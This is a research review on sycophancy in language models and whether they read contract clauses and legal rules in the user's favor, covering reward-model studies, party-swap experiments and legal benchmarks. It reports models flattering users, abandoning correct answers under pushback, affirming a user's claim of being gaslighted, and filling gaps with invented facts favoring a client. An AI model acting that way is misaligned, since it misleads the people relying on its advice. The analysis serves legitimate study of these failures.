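### What reward models learn from these choices

A reward model can exaggerate or distort what raters wanted. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers, using only questions where each model scored the correct answer highest. When they added a wrong answer suggested by the user, the models scored it above the correct answer 24% to 63% of the time.

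The model with the 63% rate is older and preferred correct suggestions only 60% of the time, so suggestions seem mostly to have disrupted its scoring. A newer model from the Allen Institute for AI favors agreement more clearly, preferring correct suggestions 99.6% of the time and wrong ones 58% of the time. Fein and colleagues tried to remove the bias by deleting a single direction from the reward models' internal representations. This worked for some other biases, such as one about length, but they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing some other problem.

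Shapira and colleagues compared answers that endorsed a user's false belief with answers that corrected it, generating 64 of each for every prompt. Public reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favored endorsement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

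Both experiments used questions with a correct answer that the reward model might be able to identify. In such cases, a reward for correctness can offset a bonus for agreement, as in the invented example. With a badly drafted lease, the reward model may be poor at identifying the correct reading, and so may the raters it learned from. Even a small bonus for good news could then determine which answer scores higher.

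Reward models can also penalize a careful answer to an unclear clause. Fein and colleagues found that reward models picked the correct answer 22.6% less often, on average, when it began with an admission of uncertainty. An answer that tells the tenant her lease could be read either way may therefore score lower than a confident yes or no. If reward models also favor good news, training could lead the model to answer "yes" when the honest answer is "perhaps".

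However, some of these preferences are about an answer's form rather than the user's interests. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that automated raters, including reward models, preferred the more structured of two answers 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1% of the time. If good news tends to come with a list of next steps, raters may be rewarding the list. Testing whether raters favor good news itself requires pairs of answers that match in length and layout and differ only in how they interpret the rule.

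### Agreement before preference training

If preference training were the only source of sycophancy, base models and instruction-tuned checkpoints should show little of it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) checked this in three open model families, using three sets of tests. One set was Perez and colleagues' opinion questions, on which a model that ignored the user's views would agree with the user about 50% of the time. The table shows how often each checkpoint agreed.

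| Model family | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

The base models already favored the user, and most of the later increase did not come from preference training. In OLMo 3, the largest rise came in a final stage of reinforcement learning without raters, on tasks whose answers a program can check. Across all three sets of tests, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training plays a secondary role.

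The instruction-tuned checkpoints had at least 92% of the sycophancy score measured after preference training. That figure includes agreement the base model already had, so it makes preference training's share of the increase look smaller than it was. In Tülu 3, opinion agreement rose 19.9 points from the base model, and preference training with DPO contributed 7.2 of them, more than a third. This is a substantial effect in that recipe, on the test that most resembles taking the user's side.

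Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly the training data expressed sycophancy, using a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes agreeing answers from disagreeing ones. In all three model families, the answers raters chose expressed it more strongly than the answers they rejected. But the example answers for instruction tuning expressed it about as strongly as the preference data overall, and the models saw 7 to 43 times as many instruction-tuning examples as preference examples. Many of the instruction-tuning examples came from leading commercial models that were already preference-trained, so some of the sycophancy that appears during instruction tuning may be copied from models whose raters liked it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

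Yao and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the conflicting results. In their experiments, base models already moved toward a claim in the prompt, and moved further when it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. The tendency to abandon an answer when the user objected came mostly from later training. A model's tendency to agree with a tenant who states her view in the question may therefore have a different origin from its tendency to give in when a tenant argues with the reply.

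In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) compared base and tuned models under pressure from other AI models. They used multiple-choice questions, mostly on history, government and philosophy, that a model answered correctly with high confidence. They then showed that model three other models' arguments for the same wrong answer. They tested four model families and presented the arguments in three ways. In 10 of the 12 comparisons, the base model gave in at least as often as its tuned version. For example, when the arguments appeared as the model's own earlier messages, Qwen2.5's base version gave in 92% of the time and its tuned version 38%.

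These comparisons are good evidence that a model can be easily swayed without any preference training. They are weaker evidence about favoring the user, because the pressure came from other models and the questions had right answers that benefited nobody in particular. Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest that RLHF partly protects a model, but the tuned versions had also been through instruction tuning, which could have provided the protection instead.

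The effect of preference training also depends on the starting model. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied this with white lies. A character tastes a friend's cake and privately gives it one to five stars, and the model picks what the character would say from options such as "amazing" and "not terrible". From many such choices, the researchers estimated how much weight a model gives to being informative, to being kind, and to appearing informative or kind. They tracked these weights through eight training runs, one for each combination of two starting models, two sets of preference data, and two training methods (DPO and a form of reinforcement learning).

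The largest changes came in the first quarter of preference training. Models trained on HH-RLHF put more weight on kindness than models trained on a synthetic dataset designed to reward truthfulness and following instructions. But the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback, and the two models still differed after training on the same feedback. The formula for the new probability gives a similar result. With the bonus from the invented example, a model that starts at 0.40 ends at 0.64, and one that starts at 0.10 ends at 0.23.

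Murthy and colleagues started with chat models, which had already been exposed to people's preferences before the first quarter of this training. The task also measures tact, and a model that spares a baker's feelings might still interpret a lease strictly. A study of how models interpret legal texts would benefit from including several checkpoints from early in preference training.

### From agreeing with a user to reading a clause in their favor

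Most of these experiments measured whether the model agreed with something the user had said, not whether its answer helped the user. These differ when a tenant writes, "I suppose my email doesn't count as notice," because an answer in her favor would contradict her. Rewarding agreement would lead to user-favorable readings only if users usually believe what suits them. People in a dispute often do, so to separate agreement from favoring the user, an experiment on legal readings should say which side the user is on without saying what the user believes.

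Yao and colleagues nearly separated the two with a sentence in which the user hopes, for personal reasons, that a certain option is correct. None of the sentences they tried made any model, including the base models, less likely to choose the option named. But merely mentioning an option has the same effect, so the result can't show that the models responded to the user's hopes.

A reward model that scores good news higher would favor the user's preferred reading of a rule only if it could also identify that reading. This is easy when a policyholder asks about a claim. It is harder when a landlord asks whether a tenant's emailed notice to move out counts. He may want the notice to be invalid so he can collect another month's rent, or valid because he has a new tenant waiting. Unless he says which, the score can reflect only a guess about what landlords usually want.

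The preference data must also contain pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other disagrees. Shapira and colleagues point out that only such pairs can create a reward gap between the two kinds of answer. If both answers tell the tenant that her email does not satisfy the clause, the rater can reward the kinder answer but not a more favorable reading. General-purpose preference data probably contains few pairs whose answers interpret a clause differently, so any habit of favoring the user would have to carry over from other topics.

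Preference training might favor the user only in tone. A model can tell a tenant that her situation sounds stressful and that she acted reasonably, and still conclude that the lease requires a signature. One of the tests Yang and colleagues used would count this sympathy as sycophantic, even though the model's interpretation of the lease hasn't changed. If sympathy is enough to satisfy raters, preference training need not change the interpretation.

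There is some reason to expect preference training to shift a model's interpretation of a rule toward the user, and not just its tone, since chat models sometimes affirm whichever side of a moral conflict the user presents. But this may not carry over to rules, because deciding who behaved badly leaves more room for sympathy than deciding whether an email counts as a signed letter.

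## Does a model read a rule in favor of the party the user says they are?

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, showed two models 60 everyday disputes, presenting each dispute twice and changing only which side the user was on. Both models moved strongly toward the user. Of the experiments covered here, this one comes closest to measuring whether models read rules in the user's favor, but they asked the models whom they would side with, not what a rule means.

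### "My side" and "their side"

The disputes fall into 15 categories and include overhanging trees, loans, inheritance and child custody. Each has a fixed set of facts and two paragraphs that tell the story, one from each party's point of view. Every prompt contained both paragraphs in full, one under "My side of the story" and the other under "Their side of the story", followed by a question about whether the model would side with "me" or "them". The model had to answer "You" or "Them".

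Swapping the labels gives two versions of each dispute. Christian and Mazor also swapped the order of the paragraphs, because a model might favor whichever story comes first. This produced 240 prompts. After they averaged over the order, the two versions of a dispute differed only in which party was the user.

The log-odds of siding with one party rose by an average of 16.10 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 9.34 for GPT-4.1 when that party became the user. The party effect is half of this rise, or about 8.1 and 4.7. If a model would otherwise have no preference, a party effect of 4.7 makes it side with the user about 99% of the time. Tuned models tend to give extreme probabilities, so these figures may exaggerate how much the user's side matters relative to the merits, but they are far too large to dismiss as noise.

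Qwen favored the user in all 60 disputes. GPT-4.1 favored the user on average but leaned against the user in a minority of disputes. Christian and Mazor point out that a bias against one user does not make up for a bias toward another, so even a model with an average bias of zero could treat many people unfairly.

Some of the effect may come from the word "You", which was always the answer that favored the user. A model that tends to write "You" whatever the dispute would appear to favor the user every time. Swapping the parties does not remove this problem, because the word moves with the user. A constant bias of 3 in log-odds toward "You" would produce a party effect of 3 by itself. GPT-4.1's reversals show that it was not just repeating a word, but such a habit could explain much of Qwen's perfect record. A better test would call the parties Person D and Person Q in every prompt, say which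 one the user is, and ask for a letter. Christian and Mazor used letters, but only in prompts that hid which party was the user.

The disputes also don't appear to depend on the meaning of a rule. In the example that Christian and Mazor print, two roommates disagree about how soon to clean up after cooking, and neither quotes a lease or a house rule. Inheritance and custody disputes may involve law, but the model was still asked whom it would side with. Someone who asks a friend "Would you side with me?" wants support as well as a verdict, while someone who asks whether an email satisfies a clause wants only the verdict. The party effect could therefore be much smaller when a model interprets a clause.

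Both models are tuned, so the experiment does not show that training caused the effect. Christian and Mazor say that sycophancy appears to result from training on user preferences, but they rely on earlier studies for this. Giving the same 240 prompts to the public base version of Qwen2.5-7B would take little compute and would show how much of the effect was there before tuning.

### Clearing both people in a moral conflict

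Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, ran a larger swap test on 11 tuned models, using 1,591 moral conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In each case, other users had cleared the poster of wrongdoing. GPT-4o rewrote each post from the point of view of the other person, who was in the wrong. A consistent model should clear one narrator and blame the other. On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48% of the pairs.

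The rate of clearing both narrators was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 40% for GPT-4o. For the seven open-weight models, it ranged from 49% to 68%. A model that decided each story by coin toss would clear both narrators 25% of the time. Some models therefore mostly picked a side while others mostly did not, a large difference that the average does not show. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

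Siding with the user is one possible explanation for the 48%, but there are two others. GPT-4o may have made the wrongdoer sound more reasonable when it rewrote the story, in which case a model could fairly clear both narrators on the texts it read. Christian and Mazor avoided this problem by giving the model both accounts every time. Also, the narrator is always the person whose conduct is in question, so a model that is lenient toward anyone accused of behaving badly would clear both narrators, whether or not they were the user.

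Cheng and colleagues helped separate these explanations by rewriting the stories in the third person. If the models had been siding with the user, they should have cleared both people much less often after this change. The rate fell only from 40% to 35% for GPT-4o and from 68% to 64% for Llama-3-8B, and it rose from 67% to 68% for Llama-3.3-70B. One-sided storytelling or general leniency therefore probably explains most of the result for these three models. The test isn't conclusive, because a model may still assume that the person at the center of the story is the one asking. Cheng and colleagues noticed that models still replied to "you" with some other third-person prompts.

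They also looked for a cause in the data developers use for preference training, by comparing the answers raters preferred with those they rejected. The table shows how often each kind of answer validated the user's feelings, how often it was indirect, and how often it accepted the user's framing of the situation without question.

| Feature | Advice questions from three datasets: preferred / rejected | HH-RLHF: preferred / rejected |
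|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings | 38% / 33% | 5% / 4% |
| Is indirect | 58% / 54% | 47% / 41% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 18% / 19% | 55% / 55% |

The differences in validation and indirectness are statistically significant, but those in framing are not. Cheng and colleagues conclude that preference training rewards social sycophancy, meaning excessive protection of the user's self-image. Their data support only the narrower claim that raters rewarded warmth and vagueness. Raters showed no preference for accepting the user's framing, which is the feature most like reading a rule in the user's favor. Cheng and colleagues did not check whether the preferred answers took the user's side in a dispute.

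Yang and colleagues ran some of the same tests on checkpoints from different stages of training. They used Reddit posts whose writers had been blamed by other users, so the models had little reason to validate them. In OLMo 3, the share of responses that validated the poster rose from 19.6% in the base model to 73.9% after instruction tuning and 87.5% after preference training with DPO. In SmolLM3, it rose from 14.4% to 62.0% after instruction tuning, then fell to 52.1% after preference training. The base model figures are less reliable because the researchers retained only 15% of OLMo 3's base responses and 32% of SmolLM3's.

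Acceptance of the author's framing, by contrast, fell from 87.7% to 70.3% with DPO in OLMo 3 and stayed almost unchanged with preference training in SmolLM3. So preference training made OLMo 3 kinder to people who had behaved badly but less likely to accept their account. One would expect this if preference training made the model's tone more favorable to the user without making its judgment more partisan.

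### "I believe" and "they believe"

A prompt can state the user's side in many ways, and the wording may affect the answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Truth Is Overridden* with multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. When they added a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", always naming a wrong option, seven models chose that option 63.7% of the time on average. All seven followed a professor's belief more often when the prompt stated it in the first person ("I believe") than in the third person ("they believe"), by an average of 13.6%. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert made little difference.

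Three of the seven models (OPT 6.7B, Pythia 6.9B and Falcon 7B) are apparently base models, since only the other four are labeled "Instruct". If so, a model can give extra weight to the word "I" without any preference training. This would not be surprising, because internet conversations contain plenty of agreement with whoever is speaking.

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, give a reason not to generalize from this. They put about 42,600 factual questions to 14 tuned models and attributed a wrong answer to various people. "An expert in this area said that the answer is X" lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points, more than any version with "I think". The largest drop, from 57% to 28%, came from "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" Seo and colleagues caution that "we" may change the task, because a model could take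 it as a cue to continue a scene in which everyone has already agreed.

The two studies used different models, and only Wang and colleagues offered a list of options, so it is hard to say why the results differ. In any case, "I" is not always the most influential word. Both studies concern the user's opinion, and neither gave the user anything to gain from an answer.

The safest way to swap parties is to write both versions in the first person, as "I am the tenant" and "I am the landlord". If a researcher instead compared "I am the tenant" with "A tenant sent this email", any difference in the model's readings could come from the pronoun.

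### From a client's story to a legal argument

People with a legal problem usually tell their side of it, and a model can favor them just by believing what they say. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* gives the example of Graciela Dela Torre, who settled a disability dispute with the company Nippon in January 2024. A year later she asked her lawyer to reopen the settlement, and he refused because she had signed a release, a document that gives up a claim. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being gaslighted. ChatGPT said yes, and she fired her lawyers.

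She asked about the lawyer's honesty, so ChatGPT may have answered without interpreting the release. But the lawyer had given the release as his reason, and a careful answer would have started with it. If he had uploaded the same letter and asked whether it was accurate, ChatGPT might well have answered yes to him too.

*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested for this kind of failure systematically, using 461 cases from Chinese and American courts. Legal experts wrote two versions of each important fact. The client-belief version gives the party's account in everyday language, and the court-record version gives what the court found and why. The fact was in dispute in about two-thirds of the 5,532 pairs.

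A language model then plays the client and answers questions using only the client-belief versions. The model under test plays the lawyer. It can ask questions for up to ten turns before it submits a memo analyzing the case. Three other language models grade the conversation and the memo against both versions of the facts. Two of the scores are useful for detecting sycophancy:

- **Fact Coverage** measures how many of the facts the model collected.
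- **Fact Resolution** measures how many facts the memo handled correctly, which can mean keeping a client's claim, correcting it or marking it as unproven.

If Fact Coverage is high and Fact Resolution is low, the model has picked up the client's story without testing it. Another score, Fidelity, measures whether the consultation supports the memo's claims, which helps distinguish a model that repeats the client's unproven story from one that adds invented facts.

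In one dispute about performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.95 for Fact Coverage and 1.00 for Fidelity, but only 0.10 for Fact Resolution. The client believed that the employer had underpaid wages, and the model built its memo on that theory without first testing whether a contract or policy gave the client a right to the bonus, or whether an entry on the pay slip was a commitment to pay. The second question is one of interpretation, and the model assumed the client's answer. A reader without the court record would have found little wrong with the memo, because everything in it came from the consultation.

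The table gives the scores of four of the 26 models, with the gap between the first two scores.

| Model | Fact Coverage | Fact Resolution | Gap | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.837 | 0.583 | 0.254 | 0.934 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.730 | 0.531 | 0.199 | 0.873 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.766 | 0.504 | 0.262 | 0.884 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.805 | 0.441 | 0.364 | 0.741 |

Grok 4.1 Fast had the largest gap. It collected almost as many facts as GPT-5.5, the best model overall, but handled far fewer of them correctly and made more claims the consultation did not support.

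A gap can also have causes other than sycophancy. A model that overlooked the importance of a fact that helped the client would lose Fact Resolution points, just as a model that uncritically accepted the client's theory would. Every model except LegalOne-8B, which collected few facts, had a gap of about 0.2 or more, and these gaps could partly reflect how hard it is to turn an interview into a legal analysis. The scores would be better evidence of sycophancy if the graders also recorded which party each error helped.

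The simulated clients behaved in four different ways, and the results suggest that a model can favor a client even when the client applies no pressure. Models did worse with clients who were reluctant to talk or who left everything to the lawyer than with clients who challenged the lawyer. In one case, a reluctant client gave short, evasive answers about an online report and a photograph. Kimi-K2.6 filled the gaps with details that strengthened the client's case, treating the report as fabricated and the person in the photograph as identifiable.

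DLawBench cannot measure a party effect, because each case has only one client. In the pay dispute, we don't know what Claude would have written if the employer had been the client. It might have taken the employer's theory for granted just as readily, which would be a large party effect, or it might have favored the employee again, which would be a bias toward workers. Zhang and colleagues chose court opinions that report the parties' claims in some detail, so experts could probably also write client beliefs for the opposing party in many cases. Researchers could then directly compare two memos on the same pay slip. Some of the difference might still come from the model's role as the client's lawyer rather than from who the user is.

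### When the user disagrees with the answer

Even if a model's first answer is fair to both parties, it could end up favoring whichever party is asking, because people object mainly to answers they don't like and the model may give in. *Resistant to Lawyers, Defeated by Disagreement*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, measured how often models abandon correct legal answers when a user objects. The test had 180 questions, mostly on American law, including bar-exam-style questions and some about contract clauses. After a model answered correctly, a simulated user objected without giving a sound legal reason. Over 6,305 exchanges, models abandoned correct answers 62.1% of the time. On questions with four options, they adopted the wrong answer the user suggested 49.6% of the time.

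Users could change a model's answer without claiming to be lawyers. The model that best resisted users who claimed to be attorneys still changed its answer on 70.7% of questions when the user simply disagreed. A model's accuracy also did not indicate how sycophantic it was. The models' first answers were correct 60.0% to 68.9% of the time, but their scores on a single sycophancy index ranged from 0.17 to 0.78.

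The study did not give the user a side, and a wrong answer isn't necessarily a favorable one. But these changes could produce a party effect. Suppose a clause is unclear, and a model's first answer favors the tenant half the time, whoever asks. Tenants and landlords both accept favorable answers and object to unfavorable ones, and the model switches its answer after 62% of the objections. Tenants and landlords would then each end up with a favorable answer 50% + (50% × 0.62) = 81% of the time. The final answers would show a party effect of about 1.45, although the first answers showed none.

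The 62% figure comes from correct answers to questions that mostly have a settled solution, so the figure for an unclear clause could be higher or lower. Still, an experiment that records only a model's first answer could miss a good deal of favoritism. The effect of training is also uncertain, since Yao and colleagues found that DPO made models in one family give in less and models in another give in more.

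### Can the user's side be relevant?

Such changes may not always be bias. A good adviser wants to know whom they are advising, and a model can infer something about the facts, the duties and the possible remedies from the user's side.

A good adviser would answer some questions differently for the landlord and the tenant in the lease example. A landlord who asks about the tenant's email has evidently seen it, whereas the tenant may know only that she sent it. In many American states, a landlord whose tenant leaves early must also make a reasonable effort to find another one, and the tenant has no matching duty. The tenant hopes to get her deposit back, while the landlord hopes for another month's rent.

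But this objection doesn't apply to all questions equally. The table shows which answers could reasonably change.

| Question | If the tenant asks | If the landlord asks |
|---|---|---|
| Does an email with a typed name satisfy "by signed letter"? | The same answer | The same answer |
| When did the notice arrive? | She knows when she sent it | He knows when he read it |
| What should I do now? | Send a signed letter today | Tell her promptly whether he accepts the email |
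| What is my best argument? | The clause exists to warn him in time, and it did | Whoever wrote the clause wanted a signature for a reason |

The answer about the email's form should be the same whether a policyholder or an insurer asks, because the words and the facts are fixed. Purushothama and colleagues asked about ordinary speakers' understanding, which doesn't depend on who is asking the model. The clause's purpose doesn't depend on that either, so a purposive reader also has no reason to change the answer.

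Legal doctrines that favor one party don't justify reading a rule differently depending on which party the user says they are. *Contra proferentem* resolves ambiguity against whoever drafted the contract, and "I am the policyholder" and "I work for the insurer" both suggest that the insurer drafted it.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for conversations in general. In its example, a team leader suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The model should keep treating this as unproven if the user merely insists or mentions their seniority, but should accept it if the user produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it. Likewise, a landlord's status gives no reason to read "by signed letter" strictly, but an earlier message in which he agreed to accept notice by email could change the outcome.

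The objection is strongest when a prompt leaves facts open. If the prompt omits when the landlord read the email, a model might reasonably assume he read it in time if he is the user, and be less sure if the tenant is. Its answers about whether the notice counts would then differ even though it read the clause the same way. A researcher can prevent this by stating in both versions of the prompt when the landlord read the email, who drafted the lease, and what both parties accept as true.

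No published experiment appears to have swapped the user's side while keeping the clause and facts fixed, in either base or tuned models. It would help if future experiments had each model list the facts it relied on before giving its reading. If a model lists the same facts for the tenant and the landlord but still reads the clause differently, the facts cannot explain the difference.

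## Does telling a model to act for one party change its reading?

A lawyer who uses a chatbot may tell it which side she is on. She may also tell it to act for that side with a role prompt, an instruction to answer as a particular actor, such as "You are the policyholder's attorney". In published experiments, role prompts changed how models summarized court decisions and what they advised clients to do. These changes are weak evidence that the models read the law differently, because a lawyer with a fixed view of what a clause means would also summarize and advise differently for different clients.

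### Arguing, advising and interpreting

Wind-driven waves damaged Tom's roof, and his home policy covers damage "from" strong wind. His lawyer could ask a model to do any of these things:

- Argue that the policy covers the damage.
- Advise on whether Tom should sue.
- Say whether damage "from" wind includes damage by wind-driven waves, given that she represents Tom.

The insurer's lawyer could make the same requests for the other side. The arguments should conflict and the advice may differ, so only different answers to the third request would show that the model's reading had changed.

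Lawyers have separate duties when they argue and when they advise. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct call for "zeal in advocacy upon the client's behalf", but they also require independent judgment and candid advice. A lawyer may tell a court that the policy obviously covers waves. If she tells Tom the same thing in private while doubting it, she fails him, because he may spend money on a case he will probably lose.

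Advice combines an assessment of the case with a recommendation, and only the recommendation should depend on the client. Suppose the repair costs $20,000, a trial would cost each side $5,000, and both lawyers think Tom has a 60% chance of winning. On average, a trial is worth 0.6 × $20,000 − $5,000 = $7,000 to Tom and costs the insurer 0.6 × $20,000 + $5,000 = $17,000. Although the lawyers agree about the clause, Tom's lawyer should advise him not to settle for less than $7,000, and the insurer's lawyer should advise it not to pay more than $17,000.

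Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* similarly says that a user's legally relevant facts and objectives should affect an answer, but the conclusion the user wants should not. It proposes giving a model the same facts and neutral task twice, with a hint about the user's preferred answer in only one version. The test would compare the model's conclusions, confidence, cited authorities and treatment of unfavorable law. This would detect a model that gives Tom the right answer but leaves out the precedent that hurts him.

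A role prompt can make a question about meaning ambiguous. Tom's lawyer gives the reading of "from" that helps Tom when a judge asks her in court, but she should give her honest view when Tom asks her in her office. The prompt "You are Tom's attorney. What does 'from' mean here?" could fit either situation. A clear test would add that the answer is for Tom's private use and should predict how a court would interpret the word.

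### Summaries of Swiss court decisions

*Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, 2025) studied how assigning a model a role affects its summaries of court decisions. OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B-Instruct each summarized 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half in criminal law and half in private law. Each model summarized every decision under four prompts, for 1,600 summaries in total. One prompt asked only for a summary. The other three assigned the role of judge, prosecutor or defense attorney in criminal cases, and of judge or either side's attorney in private-law cases.

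The prompts reflected the duties of these roles in Switzerland, where prosecutors must consider evidence both for and against the accused. Models acting as judges or prosecutors had to summarize the facts and then the legal arguments. Models acting as attorneys had to start with the arguments that would help a client in a similar position, add the supporting facts, and answer the other side's likely objections.

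In a preliminary test of o1, Cho and colleagues had another OpenAI model, o3-mini, compare each of o1's summaries with one that experts wrote for a Swiss law blog. o3-mini listed the legal points that o1 left out and gave a bias score from 0 to 10. Summaries written in the judge's role averaged about 6.5. The attorney roles scored 0.48 to 0.57 higher, and the prosecutor's role 0.15 higher. These differences are statistically significant but modest, since scores for the same case and role typically varied by about 0.7.

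The scores are also hard to interpret. The judge's summaries scored 6.5 even though the prompt required impartiality, so the score must mostly measure something other than partisanship, perhaps brevity. It counts missing points regardless of which party they would have helped. The grading prompt also described each summary to o3-mini as tailored to support a particular actor, which may have primed it to find more bias in an attorney's summary than in a judge's.

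The main analysis covered both models and measured which side the selection helped. GPT-4o extracted the facts and the reasoning from each decision. GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model then separately labeled each item as favorable, unfavorable or neutral for one party, and checked whether the summary included it. The table shows the share of favorable items included minus the share of unfavorable ones, in percentage points. The first figure in each cell comes from GPT-4o and the second from DeepSeek. A positive figure means the selection favored the defense in criminal cases and the plaintiff in private ones.

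| Prompt | Facts | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal, no role | +4.7 / +4.8 | −4.4 / −6.1 |
| Criminal, judge | +2.6 / +3.0 | −7.1 / −9.7 |
| Criminal, prosecutor | +0.1 / +1.9 | −9.3 / −10.5 |
| Criminal, defense attorney | +1.2 / +4.1 | −2.5 / −3.6 |
| Private, no role | +3.2 / −4.0 | −11.0 / −9.4 |
| Private, judge | +2.1 / +1.3 | −6.7 / −6.7 |
| Private, plaintiff's attorney | +2.2 / −1.9 | −3.5 / −4.9 |
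| Private, respondent's attorney | +0.6 / −4.4 | −4.1 / −2.5 |

In criminal cases, the defense attorney's summaries were more favorable to the defense than the prosecutor's. The gap was about 7 points for reasoning but only 1 to 2 points for facts. The selection of facts was no more favorable to the defense under the defense role than under a plain request for a summary. Cho and colleagues noticed this, and suggest that a summary written without an assigned role may lean toward the party that is defending itself or seeking relief.

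The two private-law attorneys give the cleanest comparison, because their prompts differed only in which side the client was on. The plaintiff's attorney selected slightly more helpful facts, by 1.6 points on GPT-4o's labels and 2.5 on DeepSeek's. The two sets of labels differed on which attorney's summaries contained reasoning more favorable to the plaintiff. Most of these gaps are smaller than the variation between the model combinations that Cho and colleagues averaged, so the client's side had little measurable effect on what these summaries included.

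Three annotators with Swiss legal training saw a much larger effect in a sample of ten cases. They judged every summary that o1 wrote as a defense attorney to be favorable to the defense, compared with fewer than 20% of those it wrote as a prosecutor. They may have noticed emphasis and rebuttals, which a count of facts would not capture. On average, o1 wrote 670 words as a defense attorney and 380 as a judge, yet the attorney's summaries generally contained fewer of the facts, so much of the extra length was probably argument.

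But the attorney prompts also told the model to collect helpful points, and the judge prompt did not, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the role from that of the task. Also testing "You are a defense attorney. Summarize the facts, then the legal arguments" could separate them. Even then, a summary would reveal little about how the model interprets a rule, because the court had already interpreted the law and the model only had to report it. Zhang and colleagues' simulated consultations also cast the model as the client's lawyer, but they asked it to analyze the case.

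Cho and colleagues worry that models will infer a user's role from earlier conversations and slant their summaries without being told to. They call this stakeholder drift bias. It would be harder to justify than the slant they measured, since the user would not have asked for one side's case. Their experiment did not test for this bias and included no base models.

### Advice on breaking a contract

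Two lawyers could agree on what a contract means and still give opposite advice, because lawyers disagree about whether it is acceptable to break a contract for profit. Suppose a seller has promised goods to one buyer when another offers a much higher price. If the seller can fully compensate the first buyer and still be better off, economists call breaking the contract an efficient breach. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes held that the duty to keep a contract means only that you will have to pay damages if you break it, while the philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that money alone does not make up for a deliberate breach.

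Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI’s Philosophy of Contract*, put this choice to five models and collected 158,388 decisions. In a shorter article with the same title, Rizner reports that without an attorney role, GPT-5 always recommended breach, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 71.3% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. All the models correctly calculated that the new offer had to be about $2,001, so bad arithmetic does not explain the difference. Rizner suggests that the models may have different norms about keeping promises.

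Telling the models to act as the client's attorney raised Claude's rate of favoring breach by 24.4 percentage points and lowered Gemini's by 21.0, narrowing the gap between them from about 67 points to about 22. Claude may have treated an attorney as someone who puts the client's profit ahead of moral objections, and Gemini as someone who warns against lawsuits. GPT-5's rate stayed at 100%, so any increase in how firmly it favored breach would not have shown in the results.

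These results measure the advice models gave, which could change without any change in how they interpreted the contract or the seller's obligations. The direction of the role's effect also varies between models, so a study of one company's model could easily reach the opposite conclusion from a study of another's. Rizner and Krzus compared an attorney role with no role, rather than attorneys for opposing clients, so their figures don't measure the effect of acting for one party instead of the other.

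Another of their results is more relevant to interpretation. Adding a liquidated-damages clause, which sets in advance the sum a party must pay for breaking the contract, raised the rate of recommending breach by 8.9 points on average, and by 19.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 18.1 for Claude Opus 4.1. According to Rizner, the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan found that people also become more willing to break a contract with such a clause. The models may have read the clause as permission to leave at a set price. However, a fixed sum also makes the cost of breach more certain, which would be a reason to recommend breach even if the clause grants no permission.

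Rizner is a product manager at the legal software company Filevine, which published the study as a working paper. The study recommends that firms choose their models carefully and check important advice on several models. This is sensible, but it also concerns the market that Filevine sells to. Independent researchers should repeat the experiment, preferably with newer models and an attorney for the buyer.

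### Advice on a lease

Advice can also depend on what kind of client a model is helping. Carly Snell tested this in *Artificial Incompetence?* (*Southern California Law Review*, 2025). She told GPT-4 Turbo that it was helping a client lease commercial space, and showed it 30 standard lease provisions one at a time. The client was an individual, a small private corporation, a large public corporation or a nonprofit. The model had to answer with a number from 0 (the client should accept the provision) to 100 (the client should renegotiate it).

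Snell averaged the model's five most likely answers to each prompt, weighted by probability. This method picks up small differences that a single answer would hide. For an individual and the provision describing the premises, the model gave 25 a probability of 79%, 50 a probability of 11% and 75 a probability of 7%. With the two less likely answers included, the weighted average was 31.7.

The average score was 3.98 points higher for a small corporation than for an individual, 2.99 higher for a large corporation and 3.71 higher for a nonprofit. Snell concludes that ChatGPT may discriminate against individuals. But most of the differences were close to zero, and a few provisions strongly influenced the averages. One provision scored 39.3 points higher for the small corporation, and without it the average difference for small corporations would have been about 2.8 points instead of 3.98.

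Snell did not report a significance test, explaining that the model's outputs change each time the code runs. She could still have tested the 30 paired differences for each type of client, or repeated the runs and measured how much the averages moved. The results also come from one wording of the prompt and one older model.

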